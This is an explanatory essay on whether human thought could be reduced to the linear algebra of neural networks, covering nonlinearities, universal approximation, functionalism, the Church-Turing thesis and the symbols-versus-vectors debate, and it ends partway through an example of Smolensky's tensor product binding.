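# Whether human thought can be reduced to large-scale linear algebra, and what that would mean for machine intelligence

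## What linear algebra does in a neural network, and what "reducible" can mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying and adding. Training sets the adjustable numbers that control this calculation. The chatbots now in wide use are neural networks, and most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, a basic operation in linear algebra. Their success has given an old question about the mind a new form: could a large enough network, running on ordinary computer hardware, do everything that human thought does?

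Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that reasoning is "nothing but reckoning, that is adding and subtracting". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) counts him among the ancestors of modern theories of mind. Today, some researchers hold that a big enough network would be enough for thought. Others hold that thought needs symbols and rules, that theorems of logic show no machine can think, that thought depends on a living body, or that a machine could copy all of a person's behaviour and still not think.

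Some people use the phrase "just linear algebra" to belittle machines, and others apply it to people because, they argue, brains also do little more than combine signals. In *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other*, Romero objects to the belittling use. He calls the phrase a "deepity", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word for a statement with two readings, one trivially true and the other profound-sounding but wrong or meaningless. In his view, we learn as much about a chatbot from this phrase as we learn about a brain from "a bunch of neurons firing". A reader of the essay replied that a trained model nonetheless gets from input to output only by adding and multiplying matrices, and that anyone who believes there is something more should be able to specify it in technical terms. There is something more, and it can be specified with school algebra.

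### Vectors, weights and layers

A vector is a list of numbers. Every input to a neural network is a vector. A photograph becomes a list of pixel brightnesses, and a word becomes a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The smallest working part of the network, a unit, multiplies each number in the list by a weight, then adds up the products and one further number, the bias. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. The unit then applies the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and the result is 0.70.

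A layer is a row of such units that all receive the same input. If we write out the weights of each unit as one row of a table, the table is a matrix, and the whole layer fits into one formula:

y = s(Wx + b)

Here x is the input vector, W is the matrix of weights, and b is the vector of biases (one for each unit). The curve or other simple operation that acts on each number separately is s, and y is the output vector. The number in row j and column i of W is the weight that unit j gives to input i. In a network of several layers, the y of one layer is the x of the next.

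The network is a parameterised function, meaning that its output depends on both its input and a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are its weights and biases. A training algorithm sets these parameters. It compares the network's output with the desired one, passes the error backwards through the layers, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

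The expression inside the brackets, Wx + b, only scales the inputs and adds them up, so it is a linear map, which matrix multiplication can express. (Strictly, the bias b makes the map "affine" rather than "linear", but the difference disappears if we treat the bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1.) The operation s is the nonlinearity, and it is the answer to the reader's challenge, although it looks minor.

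### Why linear maps alone are not enough

Suppose we leave s out and stack two layers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* writes out what happens:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The product of two matrices is a matrix, so two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. With plain numbers, doubling x and adding 1, then tripling the result and adding 4, gives 3(2x + 1) + 4, or 6x + 7, which is one multiplication and one addition. The same holds for longer stacks, so any number of linear layers in a row can be replaced by one.

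One linear map cannot do much. The standard example is "exclusive or", the rule for a stairway lamp with a switch at each end: the output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a linear map w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b could compute this. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so b = 0. The input (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ = 1, and by the same reasoning with (0, 1), w₂ = 1. With all three values fixed, the input (1, 1) gives 2 instead of the required 0.

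In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a stronger result about the perceptron, an early kind of unit that outputs 1 if its weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. A perceptron can compute "and" and "or", but no choice of weights lets it compute "exclusive or". Jurafsky and Martin explain why by drawing the four possible inputs as the corners of a square. A perceptron divides the square with a straight line and outputs 1 on one side of it. The two corners that need a 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. Computing "exclusive or" therefore requires a nonlinearity between linear maps, and one at the very end of the calculation is not enough.

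The commonest choice is r(z) = max(0, z), which engineers call the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With it, the formula

r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

gets every case right:

| Input | r(x₁ + x₂) | r(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

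The two middle columns are the outputs of a first layer with two units, and the last column is a weighted sum of them. The first layer gives the same pair, 1 and 0, for both inputs whose correct output is 1. Because those two corners of the square now share a point, a straight line can separate them from the other two. The textbook sets these weights by hand, but a real network has to learn a useful rearrangement of the inputs through training. Jurafsky and Martin count this ability among the main advantages of neural networks.

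A network of ReLUs is still close to linear in that its output is made of flat pieces. The course notes *Neural Networks* explain that the nonlinearity changes the effective linear map from one region of the inputs to another, and that further layers allow more complicated arrangements of regions. With enough pieces, the network can approximate any continuous curve or surface as closely as one likes, a result called universal approximation.

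### Where a language model is not linear

A language model is a network that takes in text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which have nonlinearities in at least four places.

The most distinctive is attention, the step in which the model combines information from different words. For each word, the model computes a score for every earlier word by multiplying two vectors that both derive from the text. This is already nonlinear, because a linear map multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. The model then converts the scores into shares with softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the six scores are 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1, and softmax gives the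 score of 3.2 a 74% share.

Ordinary layers of the form s(Wx + b), or close variants, sit between the attention steps. The function s is usually a smooth relative of the ReLU; a course outline, Codemia's *The Perceptron to the MLP*, gives GELU as the choice in transformers and SwiGLU as the present standard in large language models. The model also repeatedly divides each vector by a measure of its size, which keeps the numbers in a workable range. At the end, another softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. Many large models add a routing step that sends each word through only the few highest-scoring of many parallel sub-networks, and picking the highest score is nonlinear, just as max(0, z) is.

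These nonlinear steps make up a small share of the arithmetic, but without them the rest would collapse into a single matrix, which could not compute whether a stairway lamp with two switches is on. "Linear algebra", as a description of modern AI, is therefore shorthand for linear maps with nonlinearities between them, and it has the same meaning in the question of whether thought reduces to it. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a roughly accurate list of the operations: multiplication, addition, taking maximums and others.

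After the model computes its probabilities, the surrounding program picks a word, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each output therefore depends on all the input that came before it. A system's input-output function describes only which outputs follow which histories of input, not what happens inside the system. People also have input-output functions, although nobody has written one down.

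### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that human thought is reducible to a function of this kind may be making any of three claims. The approximation claim is that some parameterised function would respond much as a given person does to the same history of inputs. The explanation claim is that the function would also show how the person arrives at the response. The thinking claim is that a computer running the function is thereby thinking.

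A process can be reducible in one of these senses but not another, as baking shows. A baker who has noted the temperature and rising time of two hundred loaves can fit a curve and predict the height of the next dough to within a few millimetres. The curve approximates the rise but doesn't explain it, because it contains nothing about yeast. A biochemist could write a program that simulates the yeast consuming sugar and giving off gas. That program would explain why the dough rises, but it wouldn't produce any bread.

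A large part of the dispute is whether a simulation of thinking would itself be thinking. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging whether AI systems are conscious, contrasts a simulated hurricane, which makes nobody wet, with a simulated desk calculator, which really adds when it displays 4 in answer to 2 + 2. Hurricanes depend on water and wind, whereas calculation depends only on the pattern of operations, which gears can carry out as well as silicon. Pointing out that a simulation is not the real thing therefore doesn't settle the dispute unless we know whether a mind is more like a hurricane or a calculator, and we can't learn that by studying matrices.

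A network that approximates human behaviour may not explain it, because two systems can compute the same function by different procedures. One child may add 7 and 8 by counting on fingers while another remembers the answer, and both write 15. Even complete knowledge of the inner workings may not amount to an explanation. In an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in its entry on *Multiple Realizability*, a pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian believes and wants can predict that the next digit will be 1. A record of nerve impulses and muscle contractions would connect one way of learning the emergency number to one movement of a finger, but it would miss the generalisation that people who want to call for help dial that number however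 they learnt it. A printout of a network's weights would miss it too, even if the network predicted every key press.

Capability here means what a system can do, judged by its performance and with no claim about experience. For capability, approximation is mostly enough. A program that reliably makes the moves a chess champion would make plays at the champion's level, whatever goes on inside it. Explanation still matters indirectly, because an approximation that holds only for situations like those already recorded is much weaker than one that holds for whatever a person might meet. If none of the two hundred loaves was made with boiling water, which kills the yeast, the baker's curve will be badly wrong about dough made that way, but the biochemist's program need not be.

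### Roles, computations and materials

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role, not by what it is made of. In a simplified example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pain is whatever state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body, and a desire for the state to end. This role includes relations to other mental states, so it is more than an input-output function. Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, imagined "super-Spartans" who have trained themselves never to show pain. On a functionalist view they are still in pain, because they have an internal state that registers the damage and makes them want it to stop.

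Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation. According to the Stanford entry on *The Computational Theory of Mind*, its defenders mean literally that the mind is a computing system, not just that it resembles one. People often conflate computationalism with functionalism, but a person can hold either view without the other. For example, a functionalist may think that the role of pain involves hormones and survival instincts in a way that data processing could not replace. Computational functionalism combines the two into the view that the right computation is sufficient for a mind. Chandaria and colleagues think it is probably the dominant view among computer scientists.

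Multiple realizability is the thesis that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems. Putnam argued for it in 1967 from the range of animals that seem to feel pain, from primates to octopuses, whose nervous systems differ greatly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* gives memory as an example of something that probably is multiply realizable, and water, which is always the same molecule, as an example of something that is not. Substrate independence is a stronger thesis. In the version that *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) sets out, only the computational organisation matters, so the same mind could run on neurons or on silicon chips, as the same software runs on different hardware. Putnam's examples show at most that living nervous systems of very different design can do the same job, which is not enough to establish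 substrate independence.

Multiple realizability has also been used to argue against one kind of reduction. In Ernest Nagel's classic 1961 account, one science reduces to another when its laws follow from the other's laws, together with principles that link the two vocabularies. Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that psychology will never reduce to physics in this sense, because a single psychological kind corresponds to an open-ended variety of physical kinds. The same premise encourages people to expect minds in machines, and a person can consistently believe that a network could think while denying that psychology reduces to anything.

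David Lewis, and later Jaegwon Kim, answered that reductions are usually local. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. It is something a little different in a solid and something else in a plasma, yet physicists regard temperature as a model case of successful reduction. On this view, there could be one account of how human brains produce a belief and a separate one for networks, and a successful account for networks would not by itself tell us much about brains.

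## The case that a large enough network could do what a brain does

People who expect a large enough network to match a brain are making the approximation claim, and don't need to defend the other two. Their arguments, developed since the 1940s, come from logic, physics, a thought experiment about replacing neurons, and a theorem about functions. No single argument is enough to establish the claim, but together they make it hard to dismiss.

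### Neurons as logic, minds as tables

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts started from the observation that a neuron either sends an electrical pulse or does not, so a pulse can stand for a statement that is true or false at a given moment. They assumed that a neuron fires when a fixed number of its excitatory inputs are active together, that any active inhibitory input prevents it from firing, that signals are delayed only at the junctions between neurons, and that the wiring never changes. Their model neuron is an ancestor of the perceptron.

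For nets without loops, they proved a result that runs in both directions. The firing of any neuron is equivalent to a formula, built from "and", "or" and "not", about which sensory neurons fired at which earlier moments. Conversely, every such formula has a net whose output neuron fires exactly when the formula is true, as long as the formula is false when no sensory neuron has fired. (A neuron without input stays silent.)

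"A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" uses an illusion as its worked example. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while longer contact feels only cold. In the paper's network, the neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. A handful of units can meet both conditions.

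Nets with loops can do more, because a pulse can circulate and preserve a trace of something that happened long ago. In 1951 the logician Stephen Kleene showed that these nets can do exactly what finite automata can. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input.

McCulloch and Pitts wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation", since they knew that a neuron's threshold changes with its chemistry and that learning changes the connections. Later neuroscience has moved further from their starting point. According to Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, pulses matter for their frequency and timing, which vary by degrees, and neurons have no common clock that would turn their pulses into strings of digits. The 1943 theorems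 prove that threshold units can produce any behaviour that someone can specify with "and", "or" and "not" over a limited stretch of past input, but they don't establish whether anyone could specify a person's behaviour in that way.

In papers published in 1960 and 1967, Hilary Putnam applied a similar idea to mental states, comparing a mind to a machine table, which lists the output and the next state for every combination of state and input. A turnstile's table has two states. When it is locked, a coin unlocks it and a push does nothing; when it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. In Putnam's 1967 version, the table gives probabilities, and pain is a state of the whole organism, defined by its place in the table. The table does not specify materials, so a steel turnstile and an electronic one can share it, and any machine with a person's table would behave as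 that person does. Putnam offered this as an empirical hypothesis, which assumes that people have such tables.

### From physics to computation

An argument from physics is meant to support what Putnam assumed. Its premises are that a brain is a physical system and that a computer can calculate, to any desired accuracy, what any physical system will do. If both are true, a computer can calculate what a brain will do, including the signals it sends to the muscles. Few scientists dispute that brains are physical, so the argument's success depends almost entirely on the premise about computers. That premise is called the physical Church-Turing thesis, and people often defend it by citing the Church-Turing thesis, a different claim with better support.

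The mathematical Church-Turing thesis goes back to 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately gave exact definitions of a computable function. Turing's definition uses an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the thesis is that if there is an effective method for obtaining the values of a function, a Turing machine can compute it. An effective method is a recipe, such as long division, that a clerk could follow with pencil and paper and without any insight. The evidence for the thesis is very strong, because every serious attempt to define effective methods has led to the same set of functions. But the thesis does not cover physical processes such as thunderstorms or the firing of neurons, so it has no bearing on thinking unless we already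 know that thinking is an effective method.

Only the physical thesis covers neurons. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* calls it a "quite different thesis" that people often conflate with the mathematical one. The argument about brains uses the version in *Simulation Quantization* (2014), that computation can approximate any physical process as accurately as a given case requires. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stricter principle, requiring perfect simulation, and presented it as the physical assumption underlying the mathematical thesis. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* rejects that view and argues that the theory of computation does not rest on a principle of physics. Approximation is enough for the argument about brains, since a brain has to work despite random disturbances in its own cells.

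*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) distinguishes two readings of the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a machine can calculate. If "machine" includes anything we can describe on paper, the claim is false, because we can describe a device that takes one minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two minutes. If "machine" includes only devices that obey the actual laws of physics, the claim may well be true, but it is then a claim about those laws.

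Nobody has proved the physical Church-Turing thesis, and a proof would first need an exact definition of what it means for a physical system to compute something. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) counts the success of computational physics as evidence for the thesis, since programs already simulate many kinds of physical systems. It also reports a suggestion that physicists adopt the thesis as an axiom, much as they came to treat the impossibility of perpetual motion as a law after repeated experience.

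The thesis might also fail if there were a physical process that no Turing machine could simulate. *Hypercomputation* gives the example of measuring a rod of some strange mineral whose length is a number that no Turing machine can generate digit by digit. A computer could still store the first twenty decimal places, so a process like this would damage the argument only if the brain contained one and behaviour depended on more digits than a computer could hold. Piccinini notes that nobody has proposed a mechanism by which brains could outdo Turing machines, or produced evidence that they do, although Roger Penrose and others argue from theorems of logic that human understanding must. Chance events in the brain are a lesser difficulty because, although no program can predict them, a program with a source of random numbers can imitate their statistics.

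Even if the physical thesis is true, its consequence is modest. The thesis allows the computer unlimited time and memory, so a simulation that took a thousand years to produce each second of thought would satisfy it. The simulation might also track individual molecules and look nothing like a neural network.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

In one thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a single neuron in a working brain with a tiny device that has the same input-output function, including the timing of its signals. The neighbouring neurons receive the signals they would have received anyway, so they respond as they would have, and so do all the others, including those that move the muscles. The person's behaviour doesn't change, and the surgeon can replace the remaining neurons one by one in the same way. After all 86 billion have been replaced, the person still talks, plans and does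 arithmetic as before.

Zenon Pylyshyn used a version of this story in 1980 against the philosopher John Searle. He suggested that, on Searle's view, the patient would keep speaking normally but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. What the patient means or feels is a separate question from what the patient can do, and the conclusion about what the patient can do follows if the devices exist.

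The argument therefore depends on what the devices can reproduce. A neuron releases and absorbs chemicals, grows new connections and changes its responses with experience. All of this is part of its input-output function if any other cell reacts to it. With devices that reproduced only the pulses, the patient might converse normally for a minute but be unable to learn a new name. Other kinds of cell that affect the signals would need replacements too. Whether such devices are possible is part of the question the physical thesis is meant to answer, so the story gives that thesis no independent support. It does show that engineers would not have to find one function for a whole person, because they could copy one cell at a time and rely on the connections between cells to produce the person's behavior.

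Real copies would be slightly inexact, and small differences in a brain can grow, so within minutes the patient might say something the original brain would not have. But chance events in the cells have the same effect, and the original brain would not repeat itself exactly if the morning were rerun. A fair standard is that the patient does something the original might equally well have done. The copies can meet this standard only if their errors are no larger than the brain's own noise and do not all push the same way, because a consistent bias would add up over billions of cells.

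If numbers can represent every influence between the devices, the devices do not have to be inside a skull. They can be replaced by a program on one computer that stores each device's settings and calculates all their outputs at each small time step.

### What universal approximation proves

It remains to show that linear maps and nonlinearities can do the job of such a device. This is what the universal approximation theorem is for. Take any continuous function f of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε greater than zero. Then there are a number of units N and a choice of weights such that

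|f(x) − [a₁s(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N s(w_N·x + b_N)]| < ε

for every x in the range. Here w₁·x is the first unit's weighted sum of the inputs, b₁ is its bias, and a₁ is the weight on its output. George Cybenko proved this in 1989 for S-shaped nonlinearities such as the sigmoid. Kurt Hornik showed in 1991 that the particular curve hardly matters, since any continuous, bounded function s that is not constant will do. Moshe Leshno and colleagues extended the result in 1993 to nearly every s that is not a polynomial, which brought in the ReLU.

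For one input, we can build the approximation by hand from straight pieces. Take the function x² between 0 and 1, cut the range into four equal parts, and join the points of the curve at 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 with straight lines. The lines have slopes of 1/4, 3/4, 5/4 and 7/4. Four ReLUs produce them:

r(x)/4 + r(x − 1/4)/2 + r(x − 1/2)/2 + r(x − 3/4)/2

The first unit supplies the slope of 1/4, and each other unit switches on at its own corner and adds 1/2 to the slope. The error is largest halfway between corners. At x = 3/8 the network gives 10/64 and the true value is 9/64, so the error never exceeds 1/64. With eight pieces it falls to 1/256, and with enough pieces it falls below any tolerance we choose.

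The theorem sets no useful limit on the size of the network. If a function has ten inputs and we cut each range into four parts, the grid has 4¹⁰ cells, or 1,048,576. With twenty inputs it has about a trillion. A neuron can have many thousands of inputs, so no one could approximate it by filling in a grid. But some functions need far smaller networks. Forty ReLUs, four for each input, can approximate the sum of the squares of ten inputs to within 10/64, because the inputs do not interact. How large a network must be to do what a brain does therefore depends on how complicated a function neurons compute, which has to be measured.

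The theorem also gives no way to learn the weights from examples. It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but finding them can be intractable in general. The guarantee applies only within the chosen range, and the baker's curve had the same weakness. The four-unit network is accurate to 1/64 between 0 and 1, but for x = 10 it returns 16.75 instead of 100.

Finally, the theorem applies to functions of a fixed list of numbers, but a person's next remark may depend on something that happened thirty years ago. A network needs some form of memory for its output to depend on the past in this way.

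### Networks that can compute anything computable

A recurrent network has such a memory because it feeds some of its outputs back in as inputs at the next step. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine, and that 886 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

Their proof stores a stack of binary digits as a single number between 0 and 1. The number is written in base four, with a 1 after the point for each 0 in the stack and a 3 for each 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 beneath it is 0.31 in base four, or 13/16 in ordinary notation. To read the top digit of a stack q, the network computes 4q − 2, then changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. Here 4 × 13/16 − 2 is 1.25, which becomes 1, the top digit. Adding or removing a digit takes only multiplication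 and addition. Two such stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the place where the machine is reading.

The proof depends on numbers with unlimited digits. An ordinary 64-bit number can hold fewer than thirty entries of the pile, so on real hardware the 886 units would soon run out of memory. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers in 2019, also assuming unlimited precision.

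William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later studied transformers under the more realistic assumption that their precision grows only slowly as the input gets longer. One pass through such a model has a fixed number of layers, so it seems unable to solve some problems that require many consecutive steps. But suppose the model can write out intermediate steps and read them back, and the number of steps may grow as a fixed power of the input's length. It can then in principle solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way. As with universal approximation, the proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

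Some of these proofs assume unlimited memory, but this does little to weaken the case, because brains do not have unlimited memory either. Piccinini points out that people can follow any instructions they can memorise, on any data they can memorise, and so are general-purpose computers until their memory runs out, which usually happens quite soon. In his view, a brain without pencil and paper is equivalent to a very large finite automaton, to the extent that computability theory can model it at all. Kleene's result shows that for any finite automaton, there is a net of simple threshold units that can imitate it.

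Because a brain is finite, matching it would not require an idealised network, but the network could be absurdly large. Three hundred on-off elements have about 10⁹⁰ joint states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a network could not have a separate unit for each state of a brain. It would have to represent states by combinations of units, as the brain presumably does.

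### Which details a network could leave out

A network of practical size would have to ignore most of the brain's chemistry. Piccinini's argument from medium flexibility gives a reason to think that it could. The argument applies to functional mechanisms, which are mechanisms with a job to do, such as the heart, which pumps blood. A mechanism is rule-governed if its outputs depend on its inputs and internal states in a regular way, and medium-flexible if different materials could do the same job. Piccinini's first premise is that any functional mechanism that is both rule-governed and medium-flexible is computational. His second is that the brain's cognitive machinery is, at least in part, such a mechanism. It follows that the machinery is at least partly computational.

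Medium flexibility is a stronger property than multiple realizability. Corkscrews are multiply realizable because they come in several designs, but every design has to pull out a cork. Addition is also medium-flexible because it isn't tied to a particular material.

The first premise is close to a definition, since it follows from most accounts of physical computation. The second is empirical, and Piccinini supports it with the practice of computational neuroscience. Researchers in that field predict a neuron's output from the frequency and timing of incoming pulses, and leave out most of the biophysical detail, including more than a hundred chemical messengers. One of his examples of a rule neurons follow is rectified linear summation, the weighted sum and ReLU of an artificial unit. He also cites the success of artificial networks, which use some of the same principles in a very different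 material and have matched or surpassed people at some tasks.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "at least in part". If some of the brain's contribution to thought depends on its chemistry, the argument still holds for the rest, but gives no way to tell how much that is. The evidence from artificial networks is also indirect, because their success does not show that they work as brains do. Piccinini makes this point against people who infer the brain's design from behaviour.

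### The emergent mind

In *The Emergent Mind* (2025), Suri and McClelland make a broader case from psychology. Jay McClelland has built neural network models of perception and memory since the 1980s. *The Science of Emergence*, their summary of the book, compares neurons with ants. Ants leave a scent as they walk and follow the strongest trail. The shorter route around an obstacle gets more traffic and therefore a stronger scent, so the colony settles on it even though no ant has compared the routes. Suri and McClelland argue that thoughts and decisions arise in the same way, from the interactions of cells that are not themselves intelligent.

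The comparison alone does not favour networks, because a computer that follows explicit rules is also made of simple parts. The models provide more specific evidence. KQED's radio interview *How Intelligence* describes an early model of reading with units for strokes, letters and whole words. Connections run in both directions, so letters strengthen a likely word and the word strengthens its letters. An ambiguous shape between H and A is therefore read as H in "THE" and as A in "CAT". Each unit adds up its inputs and sends out nothing while its activation is below zero, much like a ReLU. In *The Emergent Mind*, a Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute podcast episode about the book, McClelland recalls that his colleague David Rumelhart spent several years trying to capture such mutual influences in step-by-step programs before giving up on them.

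A model of reading covers only a small part of what a mind does, and McClelland does not claim more for it. When asked whether the mind is nothing more than activity in such networks, he called it an "exciting possibility" and added that nobody fully understands how thought becomes as coherent as it seems. He suspects that this coherence has much to do with the parts of a thought influencing each other. The image classifiers he describes lack this two-way influence within a single pass, because they send signals only forwards.

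Suri and McClelland nevertheless title one part of their summary "AI hasn't caught up, but it will". The largest gap they identify is in learning. They estimate that the models of 2025 needed a hundred thousand times more training data than a person could encounter in a lifetime. If the brain is roughly this kind of network, then such a network can learn from a human amount of experience, with whatever head start its inherited wiring provides. Otherwise, the gap may mean that the models lack something besides a better way to learn. McClelland takes the first view. He expects the answer to come from research on how the connections between neurons change, and he thinks AI will need that research to close the gap.

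## The case that thought needs symbols and rules rather than vectors

Some people who think the mind computes don't expect it to compute with weighted sums. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed that intelligence requires a physical symbol system, a machine that writes, copies, combines and deletes strings of symbols. An essay on the cognitive science blog iCog splits their hypothesis into two claims. The first is that such a machine needs only the right program to be intelligent. Neural networks could still be intelligent if this is true, since there could be more than one way to be intelligent. The second is that only a physical symbol system can be intelligent. If that is true, a neural network can be intelligent only if it is also a symbol system.

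The dispute is about the parts of a system that stand for things, such as a person or a chair. Every chatbot manipulates symbols in one sense, because it runs on a digital computer, but those symbols are the digits of its weights and activations, and none of them stands for a person or a chair. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this point in 1988 in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. They note that a VAX, a common computer of the time, is physically a network of elements that switch when their input reaches a threshold. Nobody would conclude from this that its programs work by spreading excitation, and in their view we can learn just as little about how people reason from the wiring of the brain.

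### Systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that people think in a language of thought, an inner code with words and grammar. The thought that Ann loves Bob contains a symbol for Ann, one for loving and one for Bob, and their arrangement determines who loves whom. Mental processes respond to this arrangement, much as an algebra program responds to the position of brackets.

Their main argument for this view starts from systematicity, the fact that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Nobody can think that Ann loves Bob without also being able to think that Bob loves Ann. A tourist who has memorised a phrase book, by contrast, might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry has to be learned separately. Vocabulary is like the phrase book, since a person can know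 the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Grammar is different because a speaker who knows that a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, and who knows two names and the verb "loves", can form four sentences.

If thoughts have parts, it is easy to explain why someone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann, because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. A network with one unit for "Ann as the one who loves" and another for "Bob as the one who is loved" can represent that Ann loves Bob by switching on both. To represent the reverse it needs two further units, which it may not have. The unit for Ann as lover is no more closely related to a unit for Ann as loved than to one for having a handle. A designer can add the missing units or leave them out, so systematicity is possible in such a network but not guaranteed.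 Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that symbols explain systematicity and that such a network does not.

A symbol system is not automatically systematic. A programmer could write a grammar in which "Ann" may only come before the verb. The explanation depends on the further assumption that the same kind of phrase can go before or after the verb. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite some evidence for this in people, Steven Pinker's finding that children never go through a stage of treating noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects. They also bet that animals are systematic, so that an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

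An older argument appeals to productivity, the ability to understand sentences of any length. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that people are bad at this, and gave the example "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such sentences overload memory, and that others with just as much nesting, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, are easy. Pencil and paper also help, which suggests that people have the knowledge and lack only working memory. A Turing machine can use more tape without any change to its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the wiring that holds its knowledge. This objection no longer holds up well, because a transformer applies the same weights to a longer text and can therefore use the text as extra tape, up to the length that the model can read.

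### A dilemma and an early reply

Rowlands (1994), in *Connectionism and the language of thought*, describes a dilemma that systematicity poses for neural networks. If a network only associates representations that have no parts, it cannot account for much of thought. If its representations do have parts, and its processes respond to those parts, then it merely shows how a brain could implement a symbol system. Psychology would still be about symbols, just as geology is still about rocks and rivers even though their molecules can be modelled.

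Fodor and Pylyshyn reject the claim that networks replace symbols in the theory of the mind. They don't object to networks as implementations of a symbol system, and they allow that networks may also handle some mental processes, with statistical inference a likely candidate.

Many connectionists rejected the choice between symbols and vectors. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had made many attempts to build structured representations into networks, so the two sides could not be disagreeing about structure. The most explicit of these attempts uses only the matrices described in the first section.

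### Who loves whom, in matrices

Smolensky began the work in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "Ann loves Bob", Ann fills the agent role (the one who loves) and Bob fills the patient role (the one who is loved). Fillers and roles are both vectors. For example, Ann could be (1, 2), Bob (3, 1), the agent role (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1). This example leaves out the verb, which would have its own role.

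If Ann is the vector (1, 2) and Bob is (3, 1), adding them gives (4, 3) for both "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann", so the sum records who is involved but not who loves whom.

Smolensky instead attaches each filler to its role with an outer product (the simplest kind of tensor product), which is a table of each number in the filler times each number in the role. For Ann as agent, the rows are (1×1, 1×0) and (2×1, 2×0), or (1, 0) and (2, 0). For Bob as patient, they are (0, 3) and (0, 1). The sum of the two tables is a matrix that represents the sentence. To find the agent, we multiply this matrix by the agent vector.

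| | Ann loves Bob | Bob loves Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the fillers | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Sum of the outer products, by rows | (1, 3), (2, 1) | (3, 1), (1, 2) |
| That matrix times the agent role | (1, 2) = Ann | (3, 1) = Bob |
| That matrix times the patient role | (3, 1) = Bob | (1, 2) = Ann |

Retrieval works because multiplying the outer product of a filler f and a role r by another vector u gives f × (r·u), where r·u, the dot product, is the sum of the products of matching entries. The agent role's dot product is 1 with itself and 0 with the patient role, so multiplying by the agent role leaves Ann's vector unchanged and reduces Bob's to zero.

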